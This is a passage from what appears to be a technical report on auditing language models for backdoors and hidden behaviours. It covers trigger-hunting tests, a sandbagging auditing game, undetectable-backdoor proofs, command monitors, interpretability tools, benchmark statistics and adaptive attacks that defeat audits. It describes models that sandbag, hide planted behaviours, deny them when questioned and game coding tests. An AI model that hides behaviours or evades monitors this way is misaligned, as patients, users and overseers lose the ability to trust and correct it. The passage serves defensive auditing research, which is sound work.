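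A more promising test in the same paper turns up the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. If the model gives token $i$ the raw score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

A token that is a thousand times less likely than another at temperature 1 is only about 32 times less likely at temperature 2. Behaviour that normally appears only with the trigger can therefore appear without it at a higher temperature. The poisoned agents issued the malicious command on at most 0.6% of ordinary requests at the lowest temperature, but on 2% to 4% at temperature 2. The harmless agents never issued it in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2%, about 230 requests give a 99% chance of seeing the command at least once.

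This test needs only the weights and some computing time, so the clinic could run it. *SilentCall* searched for the exact command it had planted, but the clinic would not know what to look for. It would struggle to tell a planted preference for one company's drugs from noise in thousands of garbled high-temperature answers.

#### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute ran the most realistic test of an auditor who receives finished models from an opponent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during evaluation, which is called sandbagging. A red team prepared five models and gave the weights to a blue team of auditors. Two models performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks to mislead the auditors. The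 blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one hacking task | 93% | 49% |
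| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its most embarrassing mistake was Yew, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded to look larger, because the blue team had the same Llama model as its trusted reference. It expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and mistook ordinary failures for deliberate ones. The blue team probably exaggerated its estimates, since the rules required it to put at least 90% on every sandbagger to win.

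One of the ten methods discussed in the paper restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The auditors fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a task and then tested it on that task again. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking task. When it was later tested there, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. *AuditBench* (2026) gives a narrower but accurate summary, that black-box access was insufficient to identify the sandbaggers.

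The method was less good at telling sandbaggers from benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained as much on a reasoning test. Part of these gains may have arisen because the blue team saved the model at several stages of training and kept the version with the best test score, which favours a benign model as much as a sandbagger. Training could also make a sandbagger look benign. The blue team had correctly suspected Oak in the first phase, but changed its mind after training on other tasks failed to improve Oak's hacking.

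The red team had the same control over the weights as the vendor, except that the rules forbade it to train models against tests of their internal activity. A real vendor would have no such rule. However, the blue team could not try to identify the red team's original models, while the clinic knows that its model began as Llama 405B. The game also had only two sandbaggers, both made from the same Llama model, so its results can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

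Taylor and colleagues conclude that, for now, developers should remove possible sandbagging by training instead of relying on detection. This advice is sound for sandbagging because the model misbehaves on the test the auditor is running, so the auditor knows which task to train on. It does not transfer easily to the clinic's problem. A backdoor is inactive on ordinary inputs, and training on those inputs may leave it intact, which is consistent with what Hubinger and colleagues found.

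### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Let $w_0$ be an honestly trained model and $w_1$ a backdoored one, each produced with its own random choices. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $A$ that runs in a reasonable time,

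$$\big|\Pr[A(w_1) = \text{flag}] - \Pr[A(w_0) = \text{flag}]\big|$$

is so small that nobody could notice it. The first probability is the test's detection rate and the second is its false-alarm rate. A test that flags 90% of these backdoored models therefore also flags about 90% of clean ones.

The two main results need different assumptions. The black-box result covers an auditor who can only query the model. It holds for any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist, which modern internet security also assumes. The white-box result covers an auditor who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It holds only for certain algorithms that learn over "random features", where training leaves a random first stage fixed and fits a simple model on top of it. It also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions about which mathematical problems computers cannot solve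 in practice.

Training a language model adjusts all of its layers, so the white-box proof does not apply to the clinic's model. The theorem also does not contradict the Microsoft results, because it shows only that undetectable backdoors exist for some kinds of model, not how many real attackers would plant one. It does rule out a general guarantee that a clever enough test will find any backdoor.

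The white-box result also matters for rebuilding the model. The attacker in the proof can use the prescribed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If the clinic repeated such a training run with the vendor's random numbers, it would reproduce the backdoor and find that everything matched, so it has to generate its own random numbers.

In 2024 Goldwasser, working with Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, gave a partial reply to the earlier theorem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. The simplest case shows the idea. Suppose the correct answer $f(x)$ is a linear function of the input, so that for any $r$

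$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

If an input $x$ might contain a trigger, the defender can pick a random $r$, ask the model about $x + r$ and about $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Over a suitable set of inputs, each question looks random by itself, so it is unlikely to contain a rare trigger. The defender can repeat this with other random values and combine the results. This method does not require access to the weights, and it works as long as the model is right about most random inputs.

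No such pattern connects the right questions for one patient with the right questions for another. The clinic could try something similar by rewording each patient's message before the model sees it. That would probably break up a trigger made of an odd string of characters, but a trigger such as "the patient mentions back pain" would remain.

### Limiting what the model may do

Limits on the model's actions can prevent harm even if auditors don't find the backdoor. A model with no network connection can't upload patient records, however well the vendor hid the instruction to do so. Similarly, Tanveer points out that an agent's model only writes commands, and other software controls whether they run.

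*SilentCall* tests a two-stage monitor. A small classifier checks every command before it runs, and a larger language model then reviews the most suspicious ones together with the conversation to judge whether the user's request warrants them. On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. With the second stage, the monitor still caught every malicious command and flagged only 1.73% of the harmless ones, at an average delay of about half a second per command. An agent that issues a thousand harmless commands a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms daily. All the malicious commands were copies of the same upload in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, though the classifier had never seen that upload in training.

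The clinic's intake model mostly produces text, so a monitor that checks commands would miss the harm that worries the clinic most. The clinic could restrict the model to questions from an approved list and have a clinician read the patient's own answers, but the model could still steer patients by choosing which questions to ask. Steering patients toward a drug is profitable only if it happens to many of them, so the clinic could send a random share of patients to the original Llama model, with suitable instructions, and compare how often each model reports the symptoms that the vendor's drugs treat. If the difference is large, the clinic would know which cases to have a doctor review, though this would not prove malice, since EvilCorp's fine-tuning might have made its model better at finding those symptoms.

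## What interpretability results show under each kind of attacker

The fine-tuning company and the clinic both have their model's weights, so either could examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Interpretability tools translate this activity into something a person can read. Their results can seem more trustworthy than the model's answers, since a model trained to deny a behaviour may still show signs of it internally. But the internal activity depends on the weights, so the clinic's vendor, who wrote them, could have shaped that activity too.

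### How the tools work and what each one assumes

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer passes the next a list of several thousand numbers called an activation. Let $h(x; w)$ be the activation that a model with weights $w$ produces on input $x$ at one chosen layer. Many tools amount to a function $R$ that converts activations into scores, labels or sentences. Researchers fit $R$ on a model with weights $w_0$ and check that $R(h(x; w_0))$ describes that model correctly. An auditor then computes $R(h(x; w_1))$ for a suspect model with weights $w_1$ and interprets the result in the same way. This works only if the same activations represent the same things in both models.

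The simplest such tool is a probe. The auditor collects activations for two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a direction $v$. The score of a new input is then

$$s(x) = v \cdot h(x; w),$$

and a high score means that the activation resembles the first set more than the second. If the auditor fits the probe on one model and uses it on another, $v$ has to mean the same thing in both. Refitting the probe on the suspect model avoids this problem, but the auditor still has to assume that the contrast between the two sets matches the hidden behaviour. They usually can't check this without examples of that behaviour.

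A sparse autoencoder, the tool that helped two of the teams in Anthropic's auditing game, describes an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Each direction is one of the tool's features. The dictionary and people's labels for it both come from one model and one body of text, and both have to remain valid for the suspect model. If fine-tuning has added something that isn't in the dictionary, the autoencoder will miss it or describe it in terms of something else. *Watch the Weights* (2025) raises a related objection, that no substitute for the real training data, however large and diverse, can effectively capture unknown backdoors.

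An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. It relies on activations in the audited model having the same meaning as in the models it was trained on. It can also give a fluent answer whether or not it has interpreted the activation correctly.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The auditor adds a direction to the activation at every token,

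$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and watches how the model's answers change. The strength $\alpha$ matters, because too small a push does nothing and too large a one produces nonsense. The auditor has to assume that $v$ controls the behaviour in question and that a strength chosen on other models suits this one. Steering tests also assume that the model doesn't notice the intervention, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) found that models fine-tuned for the purpose could detect it.

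Qin and colleagues, whose attempts to recover triggers worked only on toy backdoors, searched for steering directions that made a model carry out the backdoored action without the trigger. They then compared those directions with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to see what they might mean. Their method therefore depends on the assumptions of both steering and sparse autoencoders.

In model comparison, the auditor subtracts the activations or weights of a reference model from those of the suspect model. This method depends less on knowing what any particular number means, but the reference has to be clean, and the auditor has to separate harmless differences from harmful ones.

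The fine-tuning company can test most of these assumptions on calibration models trained with its usual procedure. The clinic can run the same experiment, but it doesn't know how EvilCorp produced the weights or whether EvilCorp prepared for the tool. Heo, Joo and Moon showed in 2019 that someone who controls an image classifier's weights can make explanations of its decisions misleading while barely reducing its accuracy. Merrill and zekem's result on introspection adapters is a recent example of the same problem in language models.

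### What AuditBench measured

*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison of these tools so far. It uses the 56 models on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others praise everything an Anthropic researcher writes.

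The makers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing how researchers had discovered the behaviour in PRISM-4. According to the *AuditBench* summary from March 2026, the models trained on documents then confessed when asked in about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations in about 9%.

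To make the models harder to audit, the makers trained them not to confess, using two methods. The weaker method used only examples of discreet answers. The stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

The auditor was a software agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model and write that model's system prompt, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. As in the adapter's test, an audit succeeded if one of the auditor's ten guesses was correct. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so each percentage below comes from 896 audits.

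| What the agent could use | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one simple sampling tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three sampling tools, all black-box methods, are prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer), text completion (leaving the chat format) and user sampling (having the model write the user's message). The first two had worked in Anthropic's auditing game. All three tools helped a great deal when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the results, but none helped when the agent had to invent every input itself.

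Automated text completion succeeded in 58.0% of audits on average, but it worked much better on models that learned the planted behaviour from documents than on those that learned it from demonstrations. Its success rate on document-trained models was 86.6% with the weaker confession training and 82.6% with the stronger. The overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models. This difference is unsurprising, because the tool has the model continue a document.

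#### White-box tools

*AuditBench* tested five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. On document-trained models with the weaker confession training, plain chat succeeded 40.2% of the time and the white-box tools averaged 46.9%. On demonstration-trained models with the same confession training, the success rates were within a point of each other. With the stronger confession training, the white-box tools scored 3.5 points lower than plain chat on document-trained models and 3.8 points lower on demonstration-trained models.

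The one improvement is small. There were 14 models of each type, so a gain of 6.7 points means catching roughly one more model. One model alone, the version of PRISM-4 that argues against AI regulation, adds nearly six points to the activation oracle's average for its type. It was identified in one of 16 audits with plain chat, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the oracle. The researchers had developed and adjusted their tools on 12 models, including this one, and the published averages appear to include those 12.

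The sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool, still helped in this example. It reported activity related to AI governance and regulation even though the questions were generic, so the agent asked the model about AI policy and saw the bias in its answers. Two of the automated black-box tools did slightly better on this model, each succeeding in 15 of 16 audits. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Automated user sampling worked on that model because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With the weaker confession training, the method succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the demonstration-trained version.

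A tool can also produce useful evidence that the agent fails to use. On a model that cheats on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about coding and puzzles. Agents that had the simple text-completion tool didn't use it in two thirds of their audits. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agents used their time investigating them.

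The low white-box scores therefore reflect both the tools and this agent. *AuditBench* suggests that more capable agents may depend less on how the researchers package each tool. A human expert might have done better with the programming example.

The makers also found a fault in their own models. In about a fifth of 11,060 audit transcripts, the model continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. They traced this to the data for the stronger confession training, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of an answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, and the results above come from the corrected version. An agent that noticed the fault in the original models would have received no credit, because only the planted behaviour counted.

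#### Which attacker this represents

*AuditBench* ran its own training, so it had the same access as an attacker who can tamper with weights. It used that access only for conventional training, and it prepared its models to resist only attempts to extract a confession. It did not alter the weights to mislead tools that read internal activity.

A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service could come fairly close to reproducing the 28 models with the weaker confession training, which required only example texts. However, the makers trained the behaviour and the secrecy as separate adapters and added them together, which a customer might not be able to do. The stronger confession training would also require a service that accepts examples of bad answers. *AuditBench* therefore gives the company reasonably good evidence, although it has no harmless models on which to count false alarms.

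The scores probably overstate how well the tools would work for the clinic, because they measure success against a vendor who expected an auditor to question the model but did not plan for one who would read its activations. Even against that vendor, the white-box tools did no better than plain chat for three of the four types of model.

### Comparing a model with its base

None of the five white-box tools in *AuditBench* compares the suspect model with an untouched Llama, so the benchmark's main results provide little evidence about model comparison. Other work suggests that such comparison is more informative, at least for models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose.

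Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave a language-model agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. *AuditBench* reports that this agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Simple techniques could also recover some of the training data of certain models trained on documents. These methods probably work because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents.

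This is encouraging for a company whose customer has uploaded a small dataset devoted to one harmful purpose. The traces might be harder to find if the poisoned examples were a small part of a large and varied fine-tuning job. *AuditBench* similarly notes that its own models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged gradually from broader training. When an attacker edits the weights directly, there is no fine-tuning data to recover, so the method's success on fine-tuned models doesn't show that it would detect such an edit.

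Simple subtraction also picks up every harmless change. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* proposes a way to remove most of those changes first. The auditor takes a clean model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. With squared distance as the measure of mismatch, and $w_s$ for the suspect's weights, training looks for weights $w_r$ that minimise

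$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{ordinary prompts}}\; \lVert h(x; w_r) - h(x; w_s) \rVert^2.$$

The auditor then measures the same distance on new prompts. It should stay small on ordinary prompts but grow where the hidden behaviour appears, because the imitation has had no chance to learn that behaviour. A companion post, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, reports that the distance also grows on prompts that almost set off the behaviour, so a search could follow this signal towards the trigger.

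This method could help the clinic, which needs a harmless model to compare with EvilCorp's but can't get EvilCorp's clean data. It creates an approximation of one without the vendor's cooperation. The ordinary prompts must not contain the trigger, or the imitation may learn the backdoor too. The auditor must also start from a clean model, because comparing two models that share a backdoor might not reveal it.

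*Watch the Weights* presents WeightWatch, a method for the same situation, where the auditor has the fine-tuned model and its open-weight base but none of the fine-tuning data. WeightWatch looks for behaviours that fine-tuning introduced and can then monitor the model for them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work at the level of single neurons, the small units inside each layer. When neuron $j$ is active, it adds

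$$a_j(x)\, u_j$$

to the activation, where $a_j(x)$ measures how strongly the input excites it and $u_j$ is a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights. The auditor can therefore ask what excites each neuron and what it contributes, in the fine-tuned model and in the base. This requires no dictionary and no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap tried it on backdoored models, among others, and report that it helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. If that holds generally, descriptions of the base model's neurons should remain useful after ordinary fine-tuning, which is the assumption such tools need. It gives no such assurance about neurons that somebody has rewritten by hand.

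Microsoft researchers studied hand-made changes of this kind in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that AI agents could spot unusual modifications when asked to look for them, but reliable detection required the original weights. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. It adds that legitimate fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places.

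The pattern gives the clinic something specific to check in EvilCorp's file, and the clinic already has Meta's original for comparison. But edits only tend to follow this pattern, and a vendor who knows the guidance has a reason to make edits that don't.

### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

The most impressive result for probes comes from Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), which tried to predict when backdoored models would "defect", or switch to the planted behaviour. The researchers built probes from a few generic questions and answers, for example about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The questions didn't mention the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the best probes still separated prompts that would cause defection from prompts that would not, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that if an auditor picked one prompt of each kind at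 random, the probe would give the dangerous one the higher score more than 99% of the time.

Defection was easy to see in these models, along a single direction across many of the middle layers. In some cases, this was the direction in which activations differed most between coding questions with and without the trigger. Anthropic suspected that defection was so visible partly because of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate training would look the same.

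In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues asked whether the same idea could disable a backdoor, for people who download altered versions of open models. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests, most of them uploaded by individuals. Their weights all differ from the originals by design, so a difference alone doesn't show that the uploader also added a backdoor.

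Harabor and colleagues steered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters along a direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post. This worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

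Anthropic used the direction to predict when a model would defect, while Harabor and colleagues used it to try to stop the model from defecting, so their result is not a failed replication of the 2024 one. The models were also different. A direction can be a good indicator of a behaviour without helping to cause it, in which case steering along it would have little effect. The steering result does count against using a generic probe direction as an easy way to remove such behaviour from a downloaded model.

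In both experiments, the people who planted the backdoors could run the training, so they had the access of a weight-tampering attacker. Neither experiment shows how a probe would perform against an attacker who had prepared for it. The 2024 figure is most useful to an auditor with reason to think the attacker inserted the backdoor in a similar way, which the clinic cannot confirm.

### What an auditor can conclude

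An interpretability result is much stronger evidence once the auditor has reproduced the behaviour. If a sparse autoencoder suggests that the clinic's model is unusually focused on one drug, and the model then steers test patients towards that drug, the test conversations are sufficient evidence whether or not the autoencoder's labels were accurate. This holds for both kinds of attacker, and the successful agents in *AuditBench* used their tools this way.

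A negative result can't be confirmed in this way. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The value of a negative result depends on how likely the tool would have been to find the behaviour if it had been there. The company can estimate this from models it poisoned itself, but the clinic would have to estimate it for an opponent who may have chosen the weights to evade the tool.

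The table shows how this applies to the main kinds of result, assuming that the company has its training data and an intact base model and that the clinic obtained its reference model independently.

| Result | If the attacker supplied only data | If the attacker changed the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive:** a tool points to a behaviour, and the auditor reproduces it | The model has the behaviour. The training data may show whether the customer planted it or it arose by accident. | The model has the behaviour. There may be others, and the one found could be a decoy. |
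| **Positive:** a tool points to a behaviour, but the auditor can't reproduce it | A reason to search the training examples. How strong a reason depends on how often the tool raises false alarms on harmless models trained the same way. | A reason to investigate further or reject the file. The tool may also be misreading unfamiliar weights. |
| **Positive:** comparison with the base finds a suspicious change | Fine-tuning caused the change, and the company can look for the examples responsible by retraining without them. | Somebody made a change that the vendor should explain. It could still be a harmless effect of fine-tuning. |
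| **Negative:** a probe, autoencoder, oracle or steering test finds nothing | Evidence against behaviours that the tool usually catches in models poisoned through the same service. | Some evidence against a careless attacker, and very little against one who prepared for the tool. |
| **Negative:** comparison with the base finds nothing suspicious | Evidence against a behaviour added in fine-tuning, but none about poison already in the base. | Weak evidence if the vendor admits to fine-tuning the model. If the vendor claims to have changed nothing, an exact match proves that claim, but not that the base is clean. |

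## Measuring an audit's errors against a stated attacker

A tester can estimate how likely an audit is to catch a planted behaviour by running it on some models known to have one and some known to be clean, then counting the mistakes. Readers can easily misinterpret the resulting percentages, particularly if the audit will face an attacker who has read about it.

### How often an alarm is right

An audit's detection rate, $t$, is the share of bad models that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of clean models that it flags. Neither is the probability that a flagged model is bad, because that also depends on the prevalence, $p$, the share of bad models among all those the auditor examines:

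$$\Pr(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a model hub audits 10,000 uploads, of which 100 (1%) contain a backdoor. The test catches 80% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It therefore flags 80 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only about 14% of the 575 flagged models contain a backdoor.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the same problem in software that monitors computers for break-ins. In his example, a small network logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be right, so the share of correct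 alarms depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson also expected that staff who mostly saw false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

Prevalence affects negative results too. In the invented example, 20 of the 9,425 models that pass are bad, or 0.2%. That rate is low partly because only 1% of all the models were bad to begin with.

Unlike the hub, the clinic is worried about one particular vendor with a motive. A flag from the invented test multiplies the odds that a model is bad by $t/f = 16$. If the clinic puts the chance of a backdoor at 20% before the test, a flag raises it to 80% and a pass lowers it to 5%. The 20% is a guess, and nobody has a good estimate of how common backdoored models are, so a tester should give results for several values of $p$.

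Real audits can do much worse than the invented one. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) asked people to look for sabotage in research transcripts and estimate how likely it was. With a threshold of 50% on those estimates, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones. If 1% of assignments involved sabotage, only 1.6% of flags would be right, assuming people flagged at the same rates when sabotage was rare. Changing the threshold did not help much. At 30% they flagged 45 sabotaged and 36 benign assignments, and at 70% they flagged 12 sabotaged and 10 benign.

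### What a small sample can show

Tanveer's forensic scanner rated four of five backdoored files as backdoored and cleared none of 17 clean ones. Four out of five is 80%, but five files are too few to establish a rate of 80%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. The standard exact method finds the lower end by asking at what rate $q$ four or more detections in five tries would happen only 2.5% of the time:

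$$5q^4(1-q) + q^5 = 0.025, \qquad q \approx 0.28.$$

The upper end is the rate at which four or fewer detections would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$1 - q^5 = 0.025, \qquad q \approx 0.99.$$

The scanner's detection rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The share of clean files it clears could be anywhere from zero to about 20%, where the upper end comes from solving $(1-q)^{17} = 0.025$ for $q$.

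None of the 17 clean files received the "backdoored" rating, so the false-positive rate for that rating is also between zero and about 20%. At a prevalence of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, every alarm would be correct if the false-positive rate were zero, but only about 4% would be if it were 20%.

Even these wide intervals are optimistic, because they assume that the files are independent draws and that the scanner's rule was fixed in advance. Tanveer refined the rule on these same files, and some of the backdoored files are related versions in different packaging.

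A count of zero false positives is especially easy to over-interpret. In the sabotage study, none of the 49 benign assignments received a probability of 90% or more, but the true false-positive rate at that threshold could still be about 7%. Only two of the 55 sabotaged assignments reached the threshold, so at a prevalence of 1%, about one alarm in 200 would be correct if the false-positive rate were 7%. A tester would need 368 clean cases without a false alarm to bring the upper end of the confidence interval down to 1%, which for an audit of fine-tuned models could mean training 368 clean models.

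### Average and worst-case detection

Testing more models narrows the interval, but the rate still describes only how well the audit works on models made by the methods in the sample. For example, the rate for the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built covers only backdoors learned through supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose a tester builds equal numbers of bad models by ten methods, and the audit catches 95% of those made by nine of the methods and 5% of those made by the tenth. The average detection rate is 86%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth method will use it and face a rate of 5%. Testing a thousand more models in the same proportions would estimate the average more precisely, but the average doesn't apply to this attacker.

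The figure that matters against a weight-tampering attacker is the worst case. In the earlier notation, where $R_{\text{weights}}$ is everything the attacker could deliver, $H$ is the set of weights with the hidden behaviour and $A(w, I)$ is the audit, it is

$$d_{\text{worst}} = \min_{w \,\in\, R_{\text{weights}} \cap H} \Pr[A(w, I) = \text{flag}].$$

Testing an audit on known attacks can't measure $d_{\text{worst}}$, its lowest detection rate over all the models the stated attacker could produce, because the tests cover only a tiny part of that set. Even if the tester knew the exact detection rate for each tested model, the lowest of those rates would only be an upper limit on $d_{\text{worst}}$. The audit might miss every model made with a method that nobody has thought of yet.

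The average error rate is the right figure when nobody is tailoring an attack to the audit. A company looking for behaviours that arose by accident can use it, provided that its test models resemble its real ones. It is also reasonable to use the average when an attacker copies a published method without knowing how the auditor works.

A data-poisoning attacker also chooses, but from a smaller set. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that the proofs of undetectable backdoors all assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if an attacker can only poison the training data, someone with the weights can reconstruct the trigger, because training can install only a trigger that the model can learn to recognise. If this is correct, the fine-tuning company's worst case is considerably better than the clinic's, although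 the argument does not give the company a working tool.

### Testing against an adaptive attacker

Nobody can test every possible attack, so the best available substitute is to have someone try to beat the audit. In a proper adaptive test, the tester first specifies the audit completely. The attacker then prepares an attack with full knowledge of the audit, limited only by the threat model. A test for the fine-tuning company should therefore let the attacker know everything about the audit but change only the training examples.

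Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that many image-classifier defences failed such tests. Language-model defences have not done much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin got past 12 recent ones, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%, averaged over several defences on a 4-billion-parameter model. Some of this gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of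 40 vulnerable cases.

Khilar's audit compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and names the token most likely to be part of a trigger. Khilar wrote the rule down before building the test triggers, which prevented tuning the rule to fit them. The audit named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Fixing the rule in advance did not help against an attacker who knew the statistic and controlled the training. In that test, the audit succeeded on none of eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

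A single successful attack in an adaptive test shows that the audit is unreliable under that threat model, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the audit is reliable, because a more skilled or patient attacker might succeed. Egler and colleagues tried to mislead their own auditing agent and failed, which is evidence of this weaker kind.

Testers can also understate the damage by averaging in the wrong order. Let $d(a,i)$ be 1 if the audit catches case $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 if it misses. Then

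$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a d(a,i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(a,i).$$

The right-hand side is the detection rate against the single best attack. The left-hand side is the rate when the attacker can choose the best attack for each case, as a real attacker might. Athalye and colleagues recommend this second version. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, since slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

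### A study that keeps the two tests apart

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, report results on an ordinary benchmark and an adaptive test separately. They study language models that give each text one of a few labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, with a short reason for each decision. The auditor can't see the weights, the training data or the trigger, but has 256 clean examples. While the model is in use, the audit either accepts the label for each input or sends the case to a person.

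Their main method, Groundedness Drift, relies on the fact that a trigger can change a label without giving the model a good reason for it. The auditor asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary $r$ of its answer to the input $x$, and computes

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{words}}(x,r),\; G_{\text{clause}}(x,r)\}.$$

$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input, and $G_{\text{clause}}$ measures how similar the summary is to the closest clause of the input. A high score means the summary is mostly unrelated to the input. The auditor rejects an input if it scores higher than about 95% of the clean examples that the model gave the same label.

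In the main benchmark, the attacker does not know about the audit. Liu and Zou planted four standard families of backdoor in two 7-billion-parameter models on five datasets, which makes 40 combinations, and trained each combination three times. Without the audit, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. With the audit, at most 9.8% of attacks got through in 39 of the combinations, and the false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. In the remaining combination, which involved news articles, 50.3% of attacks got through.

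In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the audit and prepares the model's explanations for it. Liu and Zou ran this test on one of the two models with the news articles. They also tried a second method, Unsupported Groundedness, which prompts the model for exact quotations from the text. They then checked how the model's label changes when it is given only the quotations, the text without them, or separate parts of the text. The table gives the range over the four backdoor families for that model and dataset.

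| Attacker | Audit | Intended false-positive rate | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the audit | Groundedness Drift | 5% | 1.2% to 50.3% |
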